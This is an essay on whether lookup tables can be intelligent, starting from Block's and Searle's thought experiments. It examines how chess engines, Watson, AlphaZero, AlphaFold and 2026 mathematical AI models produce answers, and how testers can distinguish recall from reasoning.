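Another objection to Block, made by Hanoch Ben-Yami in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), is that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Questions about current events might reveal this, since a tape recorded last year contains nothing about this morning's news. Block replies that a person can be intelligent and know nothing about current events. The programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last 25 years.

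The machine also works only if the test has a maximum length, because the programmers have to know when to stop. Block points out that people have a limit too, since few could keep up a conversation for 90 years and none could for 500.

### Who did the thinking?

Block credits the tape machine's intelligence to its programmers. He doesn't think the same is true of every machine. If programmers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the solutions it finds are its own, much as a child's ideas are the child's and not the parents'. But when the tape machine makes a pun, somebody on the team had already thought of that pun for that very conversation.

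McDermott uses this against Block. Suppose an actor takes the test by typing Aunt Bertha's replies. That is cheating, since the interrogator is talking to a person. Now suppose a huge crowd of actors records a reply to every possible next message, so that the recordings are always one turn ahead of the interrogator. The actors then stay two turns ahead, then three, until they have recorded replies for the whole hour before it begins. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the interrogator stops talking to the actors. A table that people wrote therefore only relays their thoughts after a delay. It isn't a legitimate candidate for the test, so its success does not show that an unintelligent candidate can pass.

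McDermott also describes a way to make the table without any actors. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to be intelligent, if any program can be. It runs in a loop, reading a message, updating its memory and replying. Software that translates programs into a faster form often "unrolls" such loops by writing out several rounds one after another. If it unrolled an hour's worth of rounds, with a separate branch for every possible message, the result would be a lookup table, a long list of instructions of the form "if the interrogator has typed this, reply with that". The table would give the same replies as the original program, and McDermott sees no plausible stage at which the intelligence would have disappeared.

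This second argument is less convincing. The lack of a clear dividing line doesn't show that the two ends are alike, since day turns into night without one. And filling in an entry means working out how the program would reply to that message, which seems to require running the program. If running it counts as thinking, the thinking happened when the table was made. The interrogator then gets a recording of the program, just as in the first case the interrogator gets a recording of the actors.

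Block himself considers the machine unintelligent because it only matches strings, regardless of who wrote the table. In a footnote, Block says that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be equally unintelligent, although there would be no programmers to credit.

### Why a small program is different

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, thought that the job of intelligence is to avoid an "exponential explosion of search", in which each extra step multiplies the work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point to Block at a conference in 1978. Dennett's amended definition describes intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion. This rules out the tape machine, which avoids an exponential search but needs an exponentially growing memory.

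There is a good mathematical reason to care about size. Suppose a category has *N* yes-or-no clues. Each answer can be yes or no, so there are 2ᴺ possible answer keys. A program *b* bits long is one of at most 2ᵇ programs, so all the programs of that length together can produce at most 2ᵇ different keys. The share of keys that they can produce is therefore at most

2ᵇ / 2ᴺ = 2ᵇ⁻ᴺ

If someone chose the answers to a category of ten million clues by tossing coins, the chance that any program of one million bits could get them all right would be at most one in 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A program that short that does get them all right must be exploiting some pattern in the answers.

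The method for long multiplication fits on a page and gives the right answer for all 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. A table of the products would take up billions of terabytes.

Most facts of history have no such pattern. Maria Theresa died in 1780, and no rule produces that date from the dates of other rulers' deaths. No contestant, however clever, can answer every question about recorded facts without storing most of them in some form. So a large memory counts against the contestant only when a person could have worked out the answers.

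Block replies that the amended definition gives up the original claim, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. This is clearly correct, and it is enough for Block's main argument. Block also finds the condition ambiguous. If an intelligent system must avoid exponential explosion altogether, humans may not qualify, since our brains may only delay it long enough for our purposes. But if delaying it is enough, some version of the tape machine might qualify.

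Block also imagines a computer that simulates a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body. It could run for years without a combinatorial explosion, and Block thinks it arguably wouldn't be intelligent either. But he admits that his argument for this is incomplete, and the conclusion seems much less obvious than it does for the tape machine. Such a detailed simulation would reproduce everything that goes on in the brain, while the tape reproduces only the output.

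Compactness is evidence of a method, but the method may be narrow. A program for long multiplication is tiny and can correctly answer more questions than anybody could ever ask, but it is no closer to general intelligence than a table of the same answers.

### Searle's room and Watson

People often confuse Block's machine with a more famous thought experiment. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) describes Searle, who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He uses the rules to decide which symbols to hand out in response to the ones he receives, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols include a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand the story. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules has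 nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

After Watson won in 2011, Searle applied the argument to it in the Wall Street Journal under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'" The blog post *Just FYI* quotes his conclusion that "symbols are not meanings." On this view, Watson could get every clue right without understanding the clues, its answers, or the fact that it was playing a game.

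The best-known response is the systems reply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that defenders of this reply think Searle's story makes us look for understanding in the wrong place. They say that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that a person could memorize the rules and the symbols and do all the work outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that wasn't in the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders reply that one head could contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thinks the second would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

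Dennett called Searle's story an "intuition pump", a story that produces a strong gut reaction, and complained that the reaction depends on leaving out the details. We picture someone shuffling slips of paper and feel sure that nothing there understands Chinese. But a program that could discuss any story with a native speaker would be immensely complicated. It would need a lot of information about restaurants, hamburgers and why angry customers don't leave tips, and a way to keep track of the conversation. If we could picture all that, we might be less sure that nothing there understands Chinese.

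This complaint has some force against Searle but less against Block. Apart from its size, the tape machine is simple, so Block's description doesn't hide any complicated processing. Block is also wary of such intuitions. He discusses the philosopher William Lycan's point that a molecule-sized observer inside a human brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with experience.

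The two thought experiments also concern different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* concludes from Searle's story that a program can make a computer appear to understand language without producing any understanding. Block's point is that two machines might give the same answers by different methods, which Searle writes is "not the point at all". Searle would reach the same verdict about a lookup table and a program that reasoned its way to every answer, while Block accepts that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent.

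A human contestant who has memorized facts about Austria understands them, so Searle would have no complaint, but Block could still say that memorized answers are no evidence of reasoning. A program that deduces its answers from a few facts would satisfy Block but not Searle. We need Block's question to find out whether the contestant remembers the answers or works them out. Searle's question matters if we think intelligence requires understanding, but then it counts against every computer, whether narrow or general.

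### Can knowledge be part of intelligence?

Block's machine contains a vast number of correct answers but isn't intelligent, and someone who has missed 25 years of news is no less intelligent for it. These cases suggest that knowledge may be only the material that intelligence works on. A teacher or an encyclopedia can give a person more knowledge without making them any better at thinking.

But this treats knowledge as a list of sentences, and much of what people know isn't like that. Someone who knows Spanish can understand and produce new sentences quickly enough to hold a conversation. Knowing the history of Austria can be similar. A good historian has a sense of what led to what, and can often say something sensible about a document no one has seen before. Without that knowledge, the historian would be much worse at reasoning about Austria. Even the rhyming clue about Pelé's locker depended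 on everyday knowledge.

An example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker shows how hard it is to separate having information from being able to use it. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1600 − 9. Far fewer can name the prime factors of 1591, although the answer, 43 and 37, is the same information, so whether someone "knows" the factors depends partly on how we ask.

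A skeptic can accept all this and still reserve the word "intelligence" for the ability to use the information. That seems right for a stored clue and response, which are useless unless that clue comes up, but it is harder to defend for the historian, whose ability to reason about Austria consists largely of knowledge about the country.

Suppose two contestants have perfect scores in a history category, one by using a table of clues and answers and the other by having learned the history. They are then asked whether Maria Theresa was alive when the American colonies declared independence in 1776. The contestant who learned the history can work out that she was, because she died in 1780, but the one with the table can answer only if it includes that question.

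## How do real systems that excel in one domain produce their answers?

Engineers have built systems of both kinds, and several in between. Five well-known systems were each the best in the world at one thing when they appeared, but they differ in how much of an answer existed before anyone asked the question.

### Endgame tables

A chess endgame table covers every position with a small number of pieces. For each position, it gives the result if both sides play perfectly, and usually some measure of how many moves remain.

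Programmers build chess endgame tables backwards from checkmate. For example, when White has a king and queen against Black's lone king, Black's king has 10 possible squares, White's king at most 60 and the queen at most 62, if rotations and mirror images count only once. That makes at most 37,200 positions for each side to move. The program first marks every position in which Black is already checkmated. It then marks the positions from which White can move into one of these, which are mates in one. Next it marks the positions in which every legal Black move leads to a mate in one, then the positions from which White can reach one of those, and so on until a pass finds nothing new. The positions that remain unmarked are draws. Larger tables depend on smaller ones, because a capture leaves fewer pieces on the board.

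When a game reaches a position in the table, the program looks up the position that each legal move would produce and picks a move with the best result. It does not need to plan or judge who is ahead.

Since 2018, chess endgame tables have covered all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. There are about 428 trillion such positions, and the standard set of files takes up about 18.6 terabytes. That is about a third of a bit per position, whereas an uncompressed list would need at least one bit. The files can be this small because long runs of similar positions have the same result, so even the purest real example of a lookup table relies partly on patterns in the game.

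The tables give perfect play except in the rare positions where castling is still possible, which they leave out. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, far beyond what any human could find, and experts had thought some of the winning positions were draws. A program worked out the stored answers while making the tables, and no person supplied them.

The table has no entries for positions with more than seven pieces. There are about 38 quadrillion positions with eight pieces, and a full table of them would need an estimated two million gigabytes. A partial table from 2025 contains only about 1.3% of them, but it covers roughly half of the eight-piece endings that come up in real games. The game starts with 32 pieces, and *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴⁷, which is too many to ever store.

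### Deep Blue

A program that has to play whole games must therefore work out most of its moves during the game. IBM's Deep Blue did this well enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. Kasparov had won their first match 4 to 2 the year before.

Deep Blue stored an opening book of about 4,000 positions that grandmasters had prepared by hand, statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games, and endgame tables for positions with five or fewer pieces. But most middlegame positions were in none of these, so it had to search for a move. A searching program tries each of its legal moves, then each legal reply, then each answer to that reply, down to some depth. It scores the positions at that depth and works back to the current one, assuming that each side will always choose the move that is best for itself.

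People decided how the scoring worked. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the usual design, which Deep Blue broadly shared. Experts choose features of a position, such as the pieces each side has or the safety of the king, and give each feature a weight. The value of the position is the weighted sum

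*v* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

If a queen counts for 9 points and an exposed king for −1.5, a side that is a queen ahead but has an exposed king scores 7.5. Deep Blue's evaluation recognized about 8,000 features.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead eight moves, four for each side, means scoring about 35⁸, or 2.3 trillion, positions. At its top speed of 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed about three hours to do this.

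A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip most positions. Suppose it has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead at worst. It then tries move B and finds that the first reply it considers would lose it a knight. It can reject B without checking the other replies, because B is already worse than A. If the program tries the best moves first, pruning cuts the 2.3 trillion positions to about three million and still gives the same answer. Deep Blue could examine that many in about 0.015 seconds. Pruning removes fewer positions in a real game, but Deep Blue could usually look about twelve moves ahead, counting both sides, and further when the moves were forced.

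The programmers of Block's tape machine chose every reply in advance. Deep Blue's programmers can't have done that, since none of them could have beaten Kasparov. They and the grandmasters supplied an account of what makes a chess position good, which applies only to chess. According to Silver and colleagues, adapting such programs to other problems takes significant human effort. Programs on ordinary computers later overtook Deep Blue, and since 2020 Stockfish has used a neural network to help score positions.

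### Watson

A chess program can list all its legal moves, but Watson, the IBM system that won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had to make its own list of possible answers to each clue. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how it did this.

Watson's library included encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, all stored locally because it had no internet access during a game. But simply looking up the answer in a database worked for fewer than 2% of clues. For the rest, Watson first analyzed the clue, which included finding the word that gives the type of answer. In "Invented in the 1500s to speed up the game, this maneuver involves two pieces", the word is "maneuver", and the answer is castling. A sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 different words of this kind, too many for the team to handle one by one. Watson could also split up a clue. To identify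 the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, for example, it had to find the four countries and then compare their latitudes.

Watson then searched its library and extracted several hundred candidate answers from the titles and passages it found. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. If Watson didn't extract the right answer at this stage, no later step could recover it.

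A quick filter reduced the list to about 100 candidates. Watson put each candidate into the clue, searched for passages that supported the resulting statement, and ran more than 50 scoring programs on what it found. One clue was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and one passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A scorer that counted shared words couldn't separate Ford from Nixon, because both names are in the passage. Another compared the grammar of the two sentences and favored Nixon, who received the pardon. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a scorer that checked dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but not Cervantes.

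Finally, Watson combined the scores into a single estimate of how likely each candidate was to be right. It had learned from old clues with known answers how much weight to give each score. If the best candidate's estimate was above a threshold, Watson pressed the buzzer. Near the end of a game, the threshold depended on the game score, because a player who is far behind may have to risk a guess (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014, *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*). On a single processor, the whole process took two hours per clue. IBM cut this to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over about 2,500 processor cores.

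By 2010 Watson could attempt 70% of Jeopardy! clues and get about 85% of those right. In January 2011 it defeated Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, another of the show's greatest champions (Ferrucci, 2013). Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

Those totals probably exaggerate the difference in knowledge. Players may buzz only once a light comes on after the host finishes reading, and anyone who buzzes too early has to wait half a second. Watson received an electronic signal instead of a light and could press its button within about eight milliseconds. A person needs a few tenths of a second to react to a light, so Jennings and Rutter had to guess when it would come on. They probably knew the answers to many of the clues on which Watson buzzed first.

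Watson's most famous mistake was answering "Toronto" to a clue about a city with two airports, in the category "US Cities". This was the final clue of the first game, which every player has to answer, so the threshold didn't apply. Watson's confidence in Toronto was only 14%, with Chicago next at 11%, and it bet just $947. Its designers explained that category titles are often puns or only loosely related to the answers, so Watson had learned not to rely on them. A human player who had no idea of the answer would still have named an American city. Tesauro and colleagues found that people are somewhat more likely to miss a clue that another person missed, with a correlation of about 0.2. In their model of the game, they set the correlation between a human and Watson at zero.

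Watson could do a little outside its domain. IBM tested it on plainer factual questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a research competition. In 2010 it got 51% right with no changes, and 67% after the team added components and retrained the ranking. IBM later tried to turn Watson into a medical adviser, with much less success. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on one such project before shelving it, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business. General chatbots can now answer *Jeopardy!* clues without the components IBM built for the show.

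### AlphaZero

Deep Blue and Watson depended on what people already knew about chess or the world. In 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of a game and learned the rest by playing against itself.

AlphaZero uses a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then explores possible continuations. It favors moves that the network rates highly, but also explores moves it has seldom tried. The search usually produces better move probabilities, **π**, than the network did on its own.

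At first the adjustable numbers are random, and so is the play. After each game, whose actual result is *z*, training changes the numbers to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, so the network gradually learns to suggest immediately the moves that previously took a search to find. The third term keeps the adjustable numbers, *θ*, from growing too large. The improved network makes the next search better, which provides better games to learn from.

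Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches of chess, shogi and Go, with one minute per move. It played champion programs at chess and shogi. At Go, it played a version of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, that had trained for only three days, although DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
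| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used thousands of specialized chips. Critics objected that in an earlier match Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed time for each move. DeepMind later ran a 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

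AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish, about 80,000 a second compared with 70 million. Its network has millions of adjustable numbers, but chess has 10⁴⁷ possible positions, so the network can't be a list of positions and moves. It has to contain something that carries over from the positions it trained on to new ones. During training, AlphaZero discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings on its own.

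*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. The learning method is general, since it used almost identical settings for all three games, but no single trained network is. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and the one that plays chess can't play Go. For a fourth game, somebody would have to write in the rules and train another network. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, didn't need the rules written in because it learned how a game works from experience, but it still needed separate training for each game.

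Even inside its own domain, a network of this kind can have surprising gaps. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. He used a strategy that another program had found by probing KataGo for weaknesses. The strategy is to slowly surround a large group of KataGo's stones, a danger that a human opponent would have noticed.

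In easier positions, a perfect record doesn't show whether a chess system relies on storage, search or learned structure. With a king and queen against a lone king, all of these systems would force checkmate every time. An endgame table would retrieve each move, a program like Deep Blue could find it by searching, and AlphaZero would rely mostly on what its network had learned. A human club player would use a simple technique for driving the lone king to the edge of the board.

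### AlphaFold

Self-play works for games because the rules determine who has won, but there is no equivalent for proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a particular shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2020, biologists had collected about 170,000 measured shapes in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and DeepMind used these to train AlphaFold.

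To predict a protein's shape, AlphaFold takes its amino acid sequence and searches databases for similar sequences from other species. If two amino acids are far apart on the chain but tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change to one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network uses these patterns to estimate how the parts of the chain are positioned relative to each other, refines the estimate several times, and calculates a position for every atom. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

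AlphaFold's main test came in 2020, at a competition in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organizers considered a score of about 90 roughly equal to a laboratory measurement. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best method.

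None of the test shapes was in AlphaFold's training data, so it wasn't simply retrieving them. But it had learned how proteins fold from shapes that people had already measured, and its accuracy drops when a protein has few known relatives. It usually predicts a single shape, although many proteins switch between several. It can do nothing outside biology, and DeepMind had to design and train a new version, AlphaFold 3, to predict how proteins fit together with DNA and many other molecules.

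DeepMind has since run AlphaFold on more than 200 million proteins and published the predicted shapes. A biologist who wants one of these shapes can now look it up instead of running AlphaFold, and gets the same file either way. If there are few enough questions, computed answers can always be stored and looked up like this.

### Proofs that nobody had written

People chose a domain for each of these five systems and built the system around it. The AI models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 are much broader. On October 26 of that year, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture and results in complexity theory and quantum physics in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

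The mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. A circular ripple traveling inward piles up into a sharp peak at the center, but the peak is gone a moment later. According to the conjecture, waves in general focus much less at a typical instant than at the worst one, however extreme the worst is.

Mathematicians had already proved parts of the conjecture. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a Chinese news article, that Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang settled the two-dimensional case in 2019. The AI proof covers every dimension, and its key step is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. It also settles two other central problems that follow from the conjecture. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction, which people had proved in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI had the proof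 on October 18 and, the next day, a version in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The steps in a formal proof are so basic that a computer can check each one mechanically (Quanta Magazine).

This proof did not exist before October 18, so no table could have contained it and nobody could have retrieved it. The model had no doubt learned from the earlier partial results, as any mathematician working on the problem would have.

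Another result in the same announcement makes retrieval look even less plausible. OpenAI's system disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that in the worst case the number of steps needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. 杨 notes that researchers had long believed this and that hundreds of papers assumed it. A system that repeated what it had read would therefore have given the wrong answer.

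These models are far from perfect. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analyzed an earlier OpenAI release, from October 6. The company had given its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. About 63% of the results were complete solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. Although 9% is a low rate, nobody had known the answers to these problems, so a system that had only memorized every recorded fact in mathematics would have solved none of them.

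The best mathematical systems used to be specialists. In July 2024, two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of that year's six problems, writing their proofs in ordinary English. In 2026, general models moved on from contest problems to research, and they now perform best in mathematics.

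One example suggests why breadth might help. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A carefully scaled grid does slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that nothing could do much better, meaning that the best possible number would grow more slowly than *n*¹⁺ᵟ for any fixed δ above zero. Most mathematicians believed this for nearly 80 years. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs for some such δ, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

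OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Erdős's grid can be described using the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce many more pairs of points at the right distance. Specialists in algebraic number theory had known about such systems for decades, but hadn't expected them to matter for a question about points in the plane. Even an excellent system trained only on plane geometry would have lacked these number systems.

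## How can a tester tell recall from reasoning?

A perfect score in Austrian history, like a perfect record in simple chess endings, doesn't show how the contestant produces the answers, and giving more clues of the usual kind won't show it either. To find out, the quizmaster has to learn how the contestant prepared or ask something nobody could have prepared for.

### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited knowledge to build in, can give a machine any level of skill at a task. Nobody is born knowing chess, he points out, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would have served for many other things, while a machine may have reached the same level without them. This is his answer to defenders of game-playing machines, who sometimes complain of a double standard because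 a person who beat the world chess champion would seem very bright. For the same reason, answering every question in a quiz category correctly is better evidence about a human contestant than about a machine, because the human must at least be good at learning facts.

Chollet concludes that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The formal version uses a standard measure of information. H(*s*) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *s*, and H(*s* | *r*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* when it receives *r* as input. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs some task well enough. The system's prior knowledge is the share of *S* that it has before it starts:

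*P* = (H(*S*) − H(*S* | system at the start)) / H(*S*)

Experience, *E*, is the relevant information that practice supplies, also measured as a share of H(*S*). Only information that is new to the learner counts, so someone who has mastered a lesson gains no further experience from repeating it.

Generalization difficulty, *G*, is the share of *S* that would still be missing if the system had both its initial knowledge and *T*, the shortest program that gives perfect answers in practice:

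*G* = H(*S* | *T*, system at the start) / H(*S*)

Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. During practice, the learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but in the test, −0.1 is also "true". A learner that remembered both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. When the simplest rule that fits the practice examples fails in the test, *G* is above zero, unless the system's initial knowledge makes up the difference.

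Each task then contributes roughly

skill × *G* / (*P* + *E*)

to the system's intelligence. The full formula also weights tasks by how much we value them, allows for the different courses of practice a system might go through, and averages over all the tasks in question.

Suppose Anna, Ben and a machine each correctly answer 90% of a set of questions that call for some inference about Austrian history. Anna has read one book on the subject. Ben has practiced for years on old clues, and most of the questions closely resemble ones he has seen. The machine's programmers built in the answers. The figures below are invented.

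| | Skill | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Machine | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anna's result is more than 13 times Ben's. The machine gets zero, as Block's tape machine would, and it would still get zero if its list covered ten times as many questions. But Ben's low figure doesn't prove he is less intelligent than Anna. If he had read only her book, he might have done just as well, but he prepared so heavily that this test couldn't show it.

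Nobody can fill in such a table with real numbers. No program can calculate H in every case, for much the same reason that no program can always decide whether another program halts. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests and accepts that other definitions may be valid. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that everything we call intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, but agrees that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That seems right, since a historian who reasons superbly about Austria is intelligent even if she learned slowly.

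### New clues and combined facts

A tester who knows nothing about how a contestant prepared can still write questions that make the preparation less useful. The easiest way is to write new clues about well-known facts and keep the clues secret until the quiz. If the contestant was perfect on published clues but misses the new ones, the earlier answers probably came from a list of clues. Success on the new clues makes such a list unlikely, but the contestant may still be recalling every fact.

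Questions that combine facts are more demanding. "Who was emperor of Austria when the Eiffel Tower opened?" requires the year 1889 and the dates of Franz Joseph's reign, 1848 to 1916. The tester should also ask for each fact separately, to distinguish a contestant who has trouble combining the facts from one who doesn't know them. Because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of facts, a long run of right answers about freshly chosen pairs is good evidence of inference. But each inference is short, so the contestant might still fail to follow an argument with twenty steps.

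### Altering a familiar problem

In the earlier example, a Viennese baker sold 17 loaves at 23 kreuzers each and took 391 kreuzers. If the tester changes 17 to 18, a contestant who is reciting may still say 391, and one who multiplies will say 414. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used this design on school mathematics problems that a model could solve without writing out any reasoning. Each problem got two new versions, one with a single number changed, which changed the answer, and one with different wording but the same meaning. A model that recognizes only the original wording should do badly on the paraphrase, and one that has memorized the answer should tend to repeat it after the number changes.

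*GeoLaux* (2025) changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems but kept the shapes and questions the same. It used short and medium-length problems because models did best on these, so memorization should have been easiest to detect. Accuracy didn't change significantly, and the models almost never gave the answers to the original problems. This is good evidence that the models were calculating their answers, at least on problems of this kind.

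*ReverseMath* (2026) describes earlier studies in which other seemingly superficial changes to a problem changed models' answers. Its own method puts the original answer into the question and asks for one of the original numbers instead. The baker problem would become "The baker took 391 kreuzers at 23 kreuzers a loaf, so how many loaves did he sell?" The story and the numbers are familiar, but anyone who repeats the old answer, 391, is wrong.

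A model's accuracy can fall when a problem's numbers change, even if the model hadn't been reciting answers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers also change the mathematics. Multiplying 23 by 20 is easier than multiplying it by 17, and multiplying it by 19.5 is harder. A tester therefore learns more from which wrong answers a model gives than from how many. If the problem is changed from 17 loaves to 18, the correct answer changes from 391 to 414. Answering 391 then suggests recall, while 404 suggests a slip in the arithmetic.

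*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) deleted the question from each math problem and left only the story. Models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time, and GPT-4o, now an old model, did so 36.61% of the time. The paper concludes that the models may be relying on memory. That is possible, but anyone who reads that a baker sold 17 loaves at 23 kreuzers each can guess the missing question. The stronger evidence for memory is that the reasoning in the correct answers was exactly the same as for the full problem.

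### Asking for reasons and teaching new rules

A tester might ask the contestant to explain each answer. A good explanation is some evidence of reasoning, especially if the contestant can defend it against follow-up questions. But people can memorize explanations as well as answers, and a written explanation may not describe how the contestant reached the answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reports 42 failures on simple text tasks in which a model derived the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one. A contestant who can't explain an answer isn't necessarily reciting, since many people can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why.

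A rule that the tester has just made up is much harder to prepare for. For example, the tester could ask who would have succeeded Maria Theresa in 1780 if the crown always passed to the ruler's youngest surviving daughter. Her actual successor was her son Joseph II, and a contestant who is reciting will name him. The right answer under the new rule is Marie Antoinette. No history book lists her as the heir, so the contestant has to work out the answer from some knowledge of the family.

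*MatheMagic* (2025) describes a similar test in arithmetic. Models saw worked examples in which the usual rules had changed, and had to infer the new rules and apply them. Larger models such as Qwen2.5 32B partly adapted, but still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain. One model learned the answer format from the examples but still tended to rely on stored knowledge for the answer itself. With no examples, 61.5% of its answers were in the wrong format. With 32 examples this fell to 20.1%, but that was also when it gave the ordinary arithmetic answer most often.

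These models were small by current standards, and their failure doesn't show that they could only recite. People who move to a country where everyone drives on the left understand the rule but still look the wrong way for weeks.

### A test made of new rules

Chollet built a test on this principle, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside, not language or school knowledge. Official scores come from puzzles that developers can't see.

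*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes slow progress on the original 2019 version of the test. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The best contest score in 2024 was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it. According to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, the best entry in that year's contest scored 24% at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* show that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% by November 2026.

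ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the controls do. Random moves sometimes win the first level, but the designers checked that a million random moves would not win any later level. To make sure the games differed from one another, they used a practical version of Chollet's H. They considered two games too similar if a single program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

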